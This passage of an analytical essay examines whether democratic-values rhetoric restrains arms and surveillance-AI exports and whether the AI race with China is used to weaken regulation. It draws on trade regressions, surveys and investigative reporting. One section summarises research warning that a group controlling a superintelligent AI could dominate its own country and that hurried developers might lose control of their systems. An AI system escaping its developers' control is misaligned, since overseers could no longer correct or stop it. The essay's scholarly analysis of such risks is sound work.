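Their method weakens the finding. They asked whether countries that received more arms were more or less democratic, rather than whether democracies were more likely to receive arms. Johnson and Willardson point out that this reverses the question, and that the sample leaves out states that bought from neither country. The finding may also be out of date. China sent 61 per cent of its arms exports to Pakistan in 2021–25, so its record now depends heavily on one customer.

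Some statistical evidence points the other way. Johnson and Willardson cite a study of the arms trade from 1950 to 2007 in which democracies were 60 per cent less likely to trade arms with the most autocratic states than with the most democratic ones. But much of that period was the Cold War, when the two blocs mostly armed their own sides. Johnson and Willardson also cite work by the political scientist Jennifer Erickson showing that European exporters tended to favour countries with poor human rights records, but that the EU code of 1998 reduced this tendency. The effect was modest, but it came from a shared written rule, which suggests that a specific commitment does more than a minister's speech.

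### Where the weapons go now

Kelsey Hartman and Lucie Béraud-Sudreau, writing for SIPRI, found that the eight largest democratic arms exporters supplied 124 states in 2018–22. Freedom House rated 48 of these states free, 40 partly free and 36 not free. These proportions are very close to those among all countries, so a state's freedom made little difference to whether it was supplied. By volume, the United States and every European country in the group sent more than a third of their arms exports to states that were not free, and Italy sent more than two-thirds. The United States supplied more to such states than Russia and China combined, partly because it sells far more overall, but Russia and China had a more repressive mix of customers.

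The Biden years are a more direct test of values framing because the president described a struggle between democracy and autocracy. In February 2023 his administration issued a new arms transfer policy that put more weight on the risk of contributing to authoritarianism, although nobody could enforce it in court. George and colleagues report that Saudi Arabia was still the largest buyer of American arms in 2021–25, with 12 per cent of the total. The Middle East's share of American arms exports fell from 45 to 33 per cent, mostly because sales to Europe more than trebled after Russia invaded Ukraine. The volume going to the Middle East fell by only 6 per cent.

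These figures are inconclusive because weapons often arrive years after a government approves them and Trump was president for most of 2025. But they show no sign of a refusal to supply autocracies on the scale the rhetoric would suggest. In the same five years, Qatar was the largest customer of both Britain and Italy, which had not talked about autocracy in such strong terms.

### Why democracies accepted shared rules

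The Arms Trade Treaty, which the UN General Assembly passed in 2013, sets binding standards for arms exports. In *Dangerous Trade* (2015), Erickson studies 22 exporters between 1981 and 2010 and draws on 67 interviews to explain why the major exporters agreed to it. All of them except Russia and China supported the treaty, although many had long opposed shared controls. She argues that democratic governments signed because they wanted other states to regard them as responsible. Officials brought up reputation unprompted in the interviews.

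This is the best evidence in the arms trade for the view that values language constrains governments. Concern for their standing, the same motive Schimmelfennig saw in the enlargement debate, led governments to accept a rule that their arms industries had little reason to want.

But Erickson found much less change in what they sold. In *Roundtable 9-14* (Wohlforth, Busby and colleagues, 2017), Wohlforth sums up her account as a "somewhat sordid tale of cynicism", in which democracies adopt the rules for the sake of their reputation and then mostly follow their interests unless a scandal exposes them. She expects scandals to change their behavior only where a country is open about its arms sales and has active campaign groups. Signing also required little change from some governments. Johnson and Willardson report her finding that the treaty did not affect existing American policy.

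Joshua Busby, another contributor to the roundtable, thinks self-interest may explain more of the commitment than Erickson allows. Unregulated sales had harmed exporters, as when British soldiers faced British weapons in the first Iraq war, and shared rules might stop competitors from taking the sales that one country refuses. He also notes that only five of her interviews were American, compared with eighteen in Belgium.

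Exposure does not always have a lasting effect either. ECCHR's *Arming International Crimes* (2026), a report by a campaigning legal group, follows German arms licences for Israel during the war in Gaza. EU rules require a government to refuse a licence where there is a clear risk that the buyer will use the weapons in serious violations of the laws of war. German licences fell around April 2024, when the International Court of Justice was considering Nicaragua's case against Germany, then rose again. Of the €1.47 billion that Germany licensed for Israel between October 2023 and June 2026, ECCHR counts about €1.18 billion after the court's order of 30 April 2024. Germany is a hard case for any theory because its leaders regard Israel's security as a national obligation, but public attention affected the timing of its licences more than the total, which fits Wohlforth's summary.

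### Voters and politicians

The gap does not seem to arise because politicians care less about human rights than voters do. *Trading Arms, Trading Values?* (2026), by Tobias Risse and Christoph Steinert, reports four survey experiments on citizens and parliamentarians in Britain and Germany that varied the buyer's human rights record and the political and economic benefits of an arms sale. (Tobias Risse is not the Thomas Risse who took part in the debate over rhetorical entrapment.) Both the record and the benefits affected support, but citizens were no more likely than politicians to put human rights first. In every sample, respondents tended to oppose sales to states that violate human rights, even when the benefits were high, according to the Peace Research Center Prague's *Experimental research finds no elite-public gap in how human rights are weighed*.

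Other public opinion research supports the last point. *NATO’s Strategic Culture(s)*, a survey experiment with about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Italy, found that moral considerations weighed more heavily than economic or security ones in all five countries.

So indifference among voters or their representatives does not explain the gap. The Prague researchers acknowledge that their findings cannot explain why human rights have so little influence on actual decisions. This may be partly because the respondents do not make those decisions. A member of the German parliament can oppose a sale in a survey but has no vote on the licence. Respondents also give up nothing by opposing a hypothetical deal, whereas a minister who blocks a real one has to answer to an ally or a shipyard. A government can therefore ignore a principle for a long time even when the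 public widely supports it.

### From weapons to AI

Western arms companies need a government licence for every export. Much AI software can be exported without one, so the decision to sell often belongs to a company that never made the government's promises about democratic values. When a sale is criticised, the government can say it sold nothing and the company can say it broke no law. This makes organised hypocrisy easier to keep up, because the government makes the promises and a company makes the sales. Export rules written for surveillance technology may or may not close this gap.

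Software is also harder to track than warships. Johnson and Willardson left small arms out of their study because they are difficult to track and because their trade depends relatively little on deals between governments. Surveillance AI resembles small arms in both respects, and nobody keeps a record of its sales as complete as SIPRI's record of major weapons. If Erickson is right that scandals need openness, there should be fewer scandals over AI. Advanced chips are more like major weapons because they are physical goods that governments can count and only a few companies make.

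AI has far more civilian uses than a tank does. A city can use the same cameras and software to manage traffic, find a missing child or identify people at a protest, so a seller can honestly cite traffic management as a purpose. Refusing the sale would also deny the city the civilian benefits, which gives a government a better reason to allow it than it has for most weapons sales.

In other ways, the arms trade makes the case that values language changes little look stronger than it would be for AI. Governments rarely use major weapons such as fighter jets on their own people, so a democracy that sells them to a dictator can plausibly say they are for defence against other states. It would be much harder to say this about a system for identifying the dictator's citizens. Fighter jets also support alliances and large domestic industries, while face-matching software usually supports neither,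 so a democracy should lose less by refusing to sell it.

A weapons supplier can put pressure on the buyer later by withholding spare parts and maintenance. A company that runs its AI on its own servers can cut off a customer at once, but it cannot cut off a copy running on the customer's machines.

Selling surveillance AI to repressive governments contradicts democratic values more clearly than selling them weapons does, and democracies have less to lose by refusing. If they still sell it freely, that would be stronger evidence against the binding view than anything in the arms trade. If values language changes little, these sales should follow trade and alliances, much as weapons sales do. The American switch to dominance framing in 2025 should also have had little effect on who can buy American AI, except where the country's interests changed too.

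## The case that the race against autocracy loosens limits

Some critics of the AI race think that talk of defending democracy ends up weakening democratic safeguards. This is a stronger claim than that democracies fall short of their own rhetoric about values.

### How a threat becomes a permission

The political scientists Ole Wæver and Barry Buzan developed the idea of securitisation in the 1990s. A speaker, usually an official, declares a threat to the survival of something the audience values, such as the nation or its way of life. If the audience agrees, it will accept measures it would normally refuse, because ordinary politics seems too slow for an emergency. The threat may be real, but the theory is about what people will permit once a speaker has convinced them of it.

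The threat usually raised in the AI debate is that China will build the most powerful systems first. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, in an essay against safety regulation that Transformer quotes, called Chinese global dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". Anyone who accepts this will see a rule that delays American developers as help for China, whatever its purpose. The rule's supporters then have to argue about national security instead of privacy or testing. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Abiri (2025) calls the resulting policy of winning first and fixing problems later the "Regulation Sacrifice".

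Dominance framing can work this way too, since a country may fear for its power as well as its freedom. But values framing raises the stakes. A country can try to win back a lost market, while people living under a dictatorship equipped with advanced AI may never regain their freedom, so almost any domestic limit looks worth giving up. Fear of China has also created some limits, such as American controls on chip exports, which stopped companies from making sales they wanted. The limits most at risk are those that slow American developers down.

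### What happened when people used the argument

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, used the argument in April 2018, when senators questioned him about Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had harvested the data of millions of Facebook users. He said that American companies needed room to innovate in areas such as facial recognition, or "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, treats this as an argument against consent rules, although Zuckerberg also said that companies should get special consent for sensitive features. His notes for the hearing included a similar answer in case anyone proposed breaking up Facebook.

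Congress passed no consent rule, and in 2023 AI Now still described the United States as a global outlier for its lack of federal privacy protection. But Illinois had required consent for face scans since 2008. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a lawsuit under that law, and in 2021 it shut down the system that recognised people in users' photographs. The Illinois law gave technology companies a reason to want Congress to override state laws.

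The industry soon used the argument against antitrust law as well. In 2021 a lobby group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook published a paper arguing that four antitrust bills would endanger national security, and twelve former senior defence officials signed a letter making a similar argument. Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations linked to or funded by large technology companies. None of the bills became law. But President Biden, who was then describing a contest between democracies and autocracies, rejected the reasoning in a July 2021 executive order that called for more competition at home as the answer to foreign monopolies.

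California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. Opponents warned on a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it covered only the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security. His veto message did not mention China, and there is little sign that China was the reason for the veto. A year later he signed a lighter law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

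Lehane's March 2025 letter to the White House was OpenAI's formal submission on the coming AI Action Plan. By Transformer's count, it mentioned China more than thirty times. China came up in every policy proposal, including a request to loosen copyright restrictions on training data. OpenAI also argued that state AI laws could undermine national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. The July plan discouraged state regulation and promised to remove federal barriers and speed up data centre construction, but it left copyright alone. OpenAI may have had little influence on the plan, since Google had asked for similar relief and President Trump had revoked Biden's AI order before either company wrote.

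In February 2025, Google dropped its 2018 pledges not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. In the same announcement, it said that "democracies should lead" in AI. The pledges had been voluntary, and Google also had a commercial reason to drop them, because its competitors were already pursuing military work.

The most ambitious use of the argument was against state AI laws in general. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation as part of a budget bill. Senator Ted Cruz, who supported the ban, said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" without "European-style regulations". Jianli Yang, a Chinese democracy campaigner, wrote that worries about American innovation "would be far less urgent without the geopolitical rivalry". Still, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

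In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that it considered onerous, according to JBizNews' *Trump Pulls AI Oversight Order at the Last Minute*. The following June, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan proposed overriding state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, their draft would have required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast November's midterm elections, although the Democratic majorities that take over in January could bring a federal standard.

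The clearest example came in May 2026, when Trump postponed an executive order hours before he was due to sign it. The order would have asked companies to preview models with the government before releasing them, according to PYMNTS's *President Trump Delays AI Executive Order Over Competitiveness Concerns*. Trump told reporters, "We're leading China," and said he did not want to get in the way of that lead (Mitchell, 2026, *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats*).

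The race argument seems to have done best when one person could decide. It failed in the Senate, where members had to vote on the record, but its supporters succeeded in the White House, where a few advisers could reach the president. There are too few cases to be sure, and Trump already leaned towards light regulation.

### Whether a limit really helps the rival

Abiri argues that sacrificing regulation makes sense only if three assumptions hold: a developer that gets ahead can stay ahead, rules slow developers down enough to matter, and reaching the frontier first with few safeguards makes a country safer.

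His evidence on the first assumption comes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare different models' answers. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025, although private investment in AI in the United States was more than ten times China's. But Chinese models were still some months behind at the end of 2026, and how much that lag matters depends on what happens during those months. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, take seriously the possibility that AI systems will speed up AI research so much that capabilities advance very quickly. In that case, a short lead could become a large one.

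Abiri is more persuasive about China's rules. Since 2023 China has required security assessments for generative AI services before companies release them, although American opponents of regulation often describe their Chinese competitors as unregulated. Baidu had to hold back its chatbot for about six months while regulators completed an assessment. His evidence that rules can speed up innovation is weaker, because it comes mostly from other industries and from companies' accounts of their own programmes. For example, a test scheme at Britain's financial regulator cut the time firms needed for authorisation by 40 per cent. Abiri also concedes that badly designed rules can be expensive, as they were for small American banks after the financial crisis.

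On security, he argues that a country that removes its safeguards makes it easier for everyone, including its adversaries, to carry out cyberattacks and build biological weapons. It also encourages its rival to remove its own. Chinese regulators dropped a general licensing requirement from their 2023 draft, and some scholars attribute such leniency partly to competition with the West. Each government can cite the other's deregulation as a reason for its own.

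### Winning as a danger to democracy

The values argument for racing assumes that the winner will still be a democracy afterwards. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, doubt this. For the sake of argument, they accept the main premise of those who want America to race, that the first state to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly everything, would gain a decisive military advantage over all others. But they argue that whoever controlled the ASI, perhaps a single company, a project leader or part of the national security establishment, would have the same advantage over their own country, and the rest of the government would have to rely on their goodwill.

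Racing would make this more likely because the developers would have to work quickly and in secret, leaving the public no time to decide whom the system should obey. A successful American project could therefore undermine "the liberal democracy it purports to defend". Katzke and Futerman also warn, from the same premise, that a rival expecting to lose the race might attack the project before it was finished, and that developers in a hurry might lose control of what they built.

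If the dangers are this great, each state should prefer that nobody race. Katzke and Futerman model the situation as a trust dilemma. In their example, each of two states gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should therefore hold back if it expects its rival to hold back, since 10 is better than 2, and race if it expects its rival to race, since 1 is better than 0. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did.

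Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a government that puts its own survival first would build ASI despite a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it, because it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one otherwise. The payoffs are illustrative, and the outcome depends on how likely each state thinks the other is to race. Katzke and Futerman think inspections could give each side enough confidence to hold back.

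Values framing makes such an agreement harder to reach. An American president who says that China's system of government is itself the threat will struggle to explain why anyone should trust China's promises. Chinese leaders have little reason to trust a coalition that hopes for an "eternal 1991", Amodei's phrase, which Katzke and Futerman cite as grounds for Chinese and Russian alarm. Amodei's legal ban on domestic repression is meant to address the danger at home, but it would help only if a law could still restrain whoever controls a system that nobody else could resist.

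### What voters make of the argument

Securitisation needs an audience that accepts it, and the American public has accepted only part of this argument. In June 2026, 43 per cent of American adults said it was extremely or very important for their country to lead the world in AI, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). This view was held by 54 per cent of Republicans and those who lean Republican, and 34 per cent of Democrats and those who lean Democratic. People were three times as likely to think China was ahead as to think the United States was, so appeals to the fear of falling behind have some basis in public opinion.

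But opponents of regulation have not persuaded most voters. Swartz, in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, describes an April 2026 Change Research poll of 2,702 registered voters. A majority preferred stricter AI rules even if America might lose its lead as a result. A year earlier, the firm had found that most voters also wanted to keep that lead and slow China down. Polls like this ask people to choose between two short descriptions, and their answers might change after a well-funded campaign.

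GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports an older experiment, run in 2018 and published in 2019, that tested whether arguments about the race change people's minds. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, researchers on AI and public policy, randomly assigned Americans to read one of three messages or none. The first message quoted a national security official and urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China. The second quoted Elon Musk on the risk that an arms race would lead to a catastrophic war. The third combined Musk's warning with an appeal by the physicist Stephen Hawking to use AI for the good of all people.

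Only the Musk message had a clear effect, reducing agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI by 27 per cent. The message about staying ahead of China changed little. But everyone in the experiment, including those who read no message, had first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, so the results cannot show what the idea of a race does by itself. In addition, the questions were about military spending and cooperation with China, and none of the messages said that democracies deserve to win.

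A much larger experiment measured how people weigh safety against innovation without any appeal to the race. In December 2025 Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Participants chose between pairs of imaginary regulations whose features varied at random, to estimate how much each feature mattered. Regulations that put safety first did better by 12 percentage points than those that put innovation first. That gap was roughly four times the differences between public and private regulation or between national and international rules. It was widest in Britain, Germany and the United States and not statistically significant in China.

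Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people with high incomes, higher education and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety less strongly than others. The difference was one of degree, but these people are the most likely to advise governments, and an argument that most voters reject can still succeed if it persuades policymakers.

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that isolates the effect of values framing. Such an experiment would give people the same AI regulation and the same Chinese rival, then vary whether the argument against the regulation was about American power or about freedom. The closest evidence comes from Bassan-Nygate's experiments on condemning abuses abroad, where the effect on attitudes to torture at home was too small to support a strong conclusion.

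### Lobbying and dominance without the values

Companies oppose rules that cost them money whether or not China is a competitor. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, thinks regulation harms American companies' business interests, delays the benefits of AI and gives China an advantage. Sacks attended briefings on the order that Trump postponed, and he would have had reasons to oppose it even without a Chinese rival. Opponents of the order reportedly also worked on the vice president's staff. A China specialist told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done", but the 99 to 1 vote shows this is an exaggeration.

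Democracy also did not come up in most of the successful arguments. Zuckerberg talked about Chinese competitors, the campaign against SB 1047 about taking the lead, and Trump about keeping it. OpenAI's letter and Google's announcement did mention democracy, but both companies also wanted the change for commercial reasons. The timing does not suggest that values framing loosened limits, either. Biden used it and still required leading developers to share safety test results with the government, until Trump revoked his order.

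Two companies that use the framing have also taken different positions on regulation. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and asked for relief from state laws. Anthropic supported SB 53, and Amodei argued publicly against the proposed ten-year ban on state regulation. If the framing itself loosened limits, Anthropic, which uses it as much as anyone, should have been among the most eager to remove them.

A narrower version of the view survives these objections, which is that the framing makes it very hard to argue for slowing AI development but can still support restrictions on use. In 2023 Amodei told the Senate that pausing American AI development would hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values", and two years later Anthropic mentioned authoritarian governments courting American AI companies when it asked for more energy. Both were arguing against limits on the speed of development, yet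 Amodei also uses the framing to argue for limits at home. Safety testing falls between limits on speed and limits on use, since it restrains dangerous uses but also takes time.

The argument could also loosen limits on exports of surveillance AI. A company that wants to sell cameras to an autocrat can say that China will sell them if it doesn't, and that an American or European supplier would at least bring better rules. If the argument does loosen limits, officials who talk most about Chinese surveillance would accept this reasoning more readily than others, and sales would rise where Chinese companies compete for the same customer.

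## Who sells surveillance AI to whom

If values language constrains democracies, one sign would be that their companies are more reluctant to sell surveillance AI to repressive governments than to sell them other advanced technology. Customs statistics have no category for AI, so researchers have had to reconstruct the trade from press releases, news reports and leaked documents.

### How economists counted the deals

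The largest count of surveillance AI export deals is in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, by Beraja, Kao and two other economists. Its 2025 version covers 2008 to 2021. They started with the 1,300 sources behind a 2019 index of AI surveillance by Steven Feldstein, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They used software to identify the seller, buyer and year in each source, and research assistants checked the results. Only 313 of the sources described an export deal.

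They then searched the websites and press coverage of every company in Feldstein's index, and of 2,878 surveillance AI companies from a financial database in case the index was unrepresentative. They found 1,636 deals between 36 exporting and 136 importing countries. Chinese companies made 250 of the deals and American companies 215. One entry is a Huawei "safe city" system for Laos in 2015. The count includes sales to private companies, which often install such systems for governments.

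Press releases and customs records measure different things, so in their main analysis Beraja and colleagues record only whether a country bought any surveillance AI from a given exporter. They get similar results when they count deals instead. They know the price of only about 5 per cent of the deals.

### The regression

Among the hundred largest economies, American companies made an average of 2.4 surveillance AI deals per mature democracy and 0.8 per other country, while Chinese companies made 1.6 and 2.2. These averages alone can't show whether American companies prefer democratic customers, because mature democracies tend to have larger economies and buy more advanced technology of every kind. Beraja and colleagues therefore compare surveillance AI with sixteen categories of goods that customs records do cover, which are linked to fields such as robotics, drones and genomics.

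They sort buyers by Polity score, a measure of democracy from -10 to 10. Countries that score 7 or more are mature democracies, and all the others are autocracies and weak democracies. For each exporter they estimate:

trade(j, s) = β0 + β1 × LessDemocratic(j) + β2 × AI(s) + β3 × LessDemocratic(j) × AI(s) + controls(j) + error(j, s)

Here j is an importing country and s is a type of technology. The left side is 1 if the exporter sold any of that technology to that country and 0 otherwise. LessDemocratic(j) is 1 for autocracies and weak democracies, and AI(s) is 1 for surveillance AI and 0 for the other technologies. The basic controls are the size of the importer's economy and its distance from the exporter.

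The key number, β3, measures a country's extra tendency to sell surveillance AI to less democratic countries, beyond any such tendency in its other advanced technology exports. Suppose a country sells other advanced technology to 90 per cent of both mature democracies and less democratic countries, but sells surveillance AI to 40 per cent of mature democracies and 62 per cent of less democratic countries. Then β3 is 0.22, the 22-point gap for surveillance AI minus the zero gap for other technology. If values language made American companies especially wary of selling surveillance AI to less democratic countries, β3 for the United States should be negative.

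| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| β3, deals from 2008 to 2021 | 0.222 (0.103) | -0.015 (0.077) |
| β3, deals up to 2017 | 0.166 (0.099) | -0.230 (0.104) |

The numbers in brackets are standard errors, which indicate how far chance might have moved each estimate. An estimate about two or more standard errors from zero is unlikely to be due to chance alone. By that standard, Chinese companies had an extra tendency to sell surveillance AI to less democratic countries over the whole period. Beraja and colleagues found the same after allowing for Chinese aid, which might have explained why poorer autocracies bought Chinese systems. The American figure is very close to zero.

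### Whether China and the United States really differ

The estimate for China is clearly above zero and the one for the United States is close to zero, but the two are not clearly different from each other. The gap between them is 0.222 − (−0.015) = 0.237. If the estimates were independent, the standard error of the gap would be √(0.103² + 0.077²), or about 0.129. The gap would then be about 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (own calculation).

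But the estimates are not independent, because the same countries buy from both exporters. Beraja and colleagues account for this in an appendix by putting both exporters into one regression, where the gap is 0.324, about 3.1 times its standard error of 0.103. This is the better test, although it assumes that distance and the size of the buyer's economy affect Chinese and American sales in the same way. China and the United States probably differ, but the size of the gap depends a good deal on the method.

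### What an American figure near zero means

The American result means that American companies sold surveillance AI to less democratic countries about as readily as they sold them other advanced technology, once the regression allows for distance and the size of the buyer's economy. Over the whole period, there is no sign that they treated it as more sensitive. Their surveillance AI deals were still concentrated in mature democracies.

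Some American companies may still have declined sales. If autocrats want surveillance AI more than they want other advanced goods, a country whose companies served every customer would have a β3 above zero. The American figure could then reflect refusals or buyers' preference for Chinese products. Beraja and colleagues suggest that buyers might prefer Chinese products for reasons such as price, features designed for political control and possible Chinese subsidies, but they cannot separate these effects from American restraint with their data.

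The figure may also be too low, because the count relies heavily on company announcements and an American company that sells to a dictator has a reason to keep quiet. Beraja and colleagues point out that firms do publicise awkward sales, such as an American company's deal with Kuwait. They also found that China stood out just as much when they left the United States out of the comparison. Their conclusion about China therefore doesn't depend on the American count, but that count could still miss unannounced deals.

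Up to 2017, American companies were 23 percentage points less likely to sell surveillance AI to less democratic countries than their other trade would suggest. Once Beraja and colleagues add the deals from 2018 to 2021, the difference almost disappears. In those years, American talk of an AI race took off and a few companies announced that they would refuse some of these sales. If this language was restraining sellers, the difference should have grown.

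At least part of the change may come from how the regression counts sales. It records only whether a country has ever bought from an exporter, so repeat sales to Germany, for example, don't count. American companies may have reached most of their likely customers among rich democracies first, so less democratic countries would make up more of the new customers. The earlier sample also contains fewer than half of the deals.

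### Buying in years of unrest

Beraja and colleagues measured unrest in less democratic countries from a database of news reports on protests, violence, threats and similar events, and compared each country with itself in other years. When unrest was one standard deviation higher, a country was about 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI that year, depending on the controls. The simplest estimate is 7.3 points with a standard error of 4.1, so the evidence is suggestive rather than strong.

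Other results support the idea that governments were buying in response to unrest. Purchases did not rise in the years before the unrest, mature democracies did not buy more Chinese surveillance AI when they had unrest, and less democratic countries did not buy more of China's other advanced technology.

Beraja and colleagues report no such pattern for American exports. However, their American estimates are larger than the Chinese ones, ranging from 0.110 to 0.236, with standard errors of about 0.14 to 0.15. These estimates are too imprecise to rule out that governments facing protests also turned to American suppliers.

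Beraja and colleagues also examined how the quality of elections changed in 46 less democratic countries between the mid-2000s and about 2020. Election quality declined more in countries that bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest. The association was about as strong for American surveillance AI, although less precisely estimated. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that the cameras caused the decline, since a government that is tightening its control may both buy cameras and interfere with elections. But the result suggests that American companies were among the suppliers of governments that were tightening control.

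### Who uses it

In *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance*, Feldstein (2019) counted countries that use AI surveillance, not sales, and found evidence of it in 75 of 176 countries. Chinese companies had supplied 63 countries, and Huawei had supplied at least 50 of them. American companies had supplied 32, led by IBM with 11, Palantir with nine and Cisco with six.

Feldstein found AI surveillance in 51 per cent of advanced democracies and 37 per cent of closed autocracies. He concluded that a country's type of government was a poor predictor of whether it would adopt the technology. Military spending was a better predictor, since 40 of the 50 biggest military spenders had the technology. He also found that repressive governments rarely relied on a single supplier. In Saudi Arabia, Huawei was helping to build "safe cities", while the British company BAE had sold mass surveillance systems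 and Japan's NEC was selling facial recognition cameras.

These figures show how widely the technology had spread by 2019, but not how governments used it. Feldstein had one full-time researcher and some volunteers, and his index records whether a system is present, but not its scale or whether its use was lawful. A town with a few smart cameras therefore counts the same as Xinjiang, the region where China has detained around a million people, most of them Uyghurs. In *Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper*, IPVM, a publication that covers the video surveillance industry, objected that the index misjudged how much more China uses the technology than Western democracies do, and found serious mistakes in its list of each country's main suppliers. Feldstein revised parts of the work in response. His 2022 update, *Global Struggle Over AI Surveillance*, identified 97 countries with AI surveillance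 tools, 52 of them democracies.

*The Disruptive Politics of AI* (Feldstein and Joshi, September 2026) reports that average scores for digital repression rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025. The score covers surveillance, censorship, internet shutdowns and disinformation. It rose in China and Russia, but also in countries with a record of little repression, including the United States, Argentina and Italy. Feldstein and Joshi think AI is a large part of the reason, because it lets security services search messages, bank records and camera footage much faster and at falling cost.

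Feldstein and Joshi give no trade figures in their introduction, so these scores do not show who supplied the tools. The scores do suggest a problem with judging exporters by the kind of government they sell to. A surveillance system can outlast the government that bought it, so a sale to a mature democracy may look quite different after an election.

### Western sales to Chinese police

China is the most important customer for judging values framing, but the regression counts it as only one importing country. An American company that equipped police forces across China would therefore affect the American estimate no more than one that sold a single system to Kuwait.

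*Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, found that American companies had sold billions of dollars' worth of technology to Chinese police, government agencies and surveillance companies over a quarter of a century. German, Japanese and South Korean companies also supplied technology, but American ones were by far the largest suppliers. The investigation drew on leaked emails, classified blueprints, procurement records and interviews with more than 100 engineers, executives, officials and police officers.

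Much of this was ordinary computing equipment, such as servers and databases, and some of the sales predate modern AI. But the buyers' purposes were often clear. In 2009 IBM worked with Huadi, a Chinese state-owned defence contractor, on the second phase of the Golden Shield, a programme to digitise Chinese policing. The project's blueprint included the phrase "Consolidate Communist Party rule".

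IBM also licensed a Shanghai company, Landasoft, to sell its i2 software, which helps police find connections in large amounts of data. According to leaked emails, Landasoft later copied i2 to make its own product. That product powered the platform that police in Xinjiang used to choose people for questioning and detention. The platform flagged 24,412 people as suspicious in one week in 2017, and the authorities detained most of them. IBM told AP that it had ended its relationship with Landasoft in 2014, and described any past dealings with Chinese agencies as "old, stale interactions".

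Other sales involved AI directly. Nvidia and Intel worked with China's three biggest surveillance companies to add AI to their cameras until American sanctions stopped them. In 2019 Dell and a Chinese partner advertised a laptop with "all-race recognition".

The flow of American technology slowed considerably from 2019, after public outrage and sanctions over Xinjiang. But in 2022 Dell and its then subsidiary VMware were still selling software and storage to police in Xinjiang and Tibet, or to organisations that supplied those police with data. Police forces were still paying to maintain American equipment in 2025. The companies that responded to AP said they had complied with the law, and they may well have, because American export rules at the time left out much of what they sold.

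### Whether the language held sellers back

Comparing many exporters shows the effect of values language better than comparing only China and the United States. Beraja and colleagues found that the United States and most other exporting countries had no particular tendency to sell surveillance AI to less democratic buyers. American leaders talked more than most about a contest with autocracy, but American companies do not stand out as more careful.

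The timing also gives the binding view little support. American sellers' clearest tilt towards democracies came before the AI race became a common theme in Washington, and it faded afterwards. Sales to Chinese police fell about two years after talk of the race began, which fits the view better, but sanctions explain much of the fall and fear of Chinese power was also growing. Beraja's data end in 2021, the year President Biden took office, so they miss most of his campaign against autocracy and all of the change in language that followed.

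Some companies refused legal sales. Of the 23 American companies in the data, Beraja and colleagues found three with policies against exports of this kind. IBM refuses customers by type of government, Microsoft does not sell to police departments, and Google does not sell to governments at all. These policies are the best signs of restraint in the data, and IBM's is close to what values framing would require. Nobody has shown how much revenue the companies lost because of them. IBM says it stopped selling to police in Xinjiang and Tibet in 2015, before talk of an AI race was common, so its caution did not begin with that talk.

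The longest attempt to shame a supplier targeted Cisco, the American maker of networking equipment. In 2008 journalists obtained documents showing that Cisco treated the Golden Shield as a sales opportunity. According to a presentation from the same year, its products could identify over 90 per cent of online material from Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China had banned. Congress demanded answers from technology companies, and in 2011 Falun Gong members sued Cisco, accusing it of tailoring technology that it knew the police would use to track, detain and torture believers. Cisco denies this.

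American sales to Chinese police continued through the following decade. According to Associated Press' *Supreme Court kills suit claiming Cisco's technology helped China persecute Falun Gong* (2026), both Republican and Democratic administrations encouraged American companies to sell such technology despite activists' warnings. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ended a lawsuit claiming that Cisco had helped China persecute Falun Gong. It held, by six votes to three, that courts may not create new grounds for suing over violations of international law, so it did not decide whether Cisco had helped the persecution. The Trump administration had sided with Cisco, according to Reuters' *U.S. Supreme Court ends suit alleging Cisco helped China pursue Falun Gong* (2026).

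David Scheffer, a former American ambassador for war crimes issues who joined a brief supporting the plaintiffs, thinks the ruling removes an important deterrent. In *The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* (2026), he argues that companies can now help repressive governments without fear of civil liability under federal law, although victims may still be able to sue in state or foreign courts. The administration's position fits the idea that dropping values language removed a constraint, but previous administrations also encouraged the trade, which suggests the constraint was already weak.

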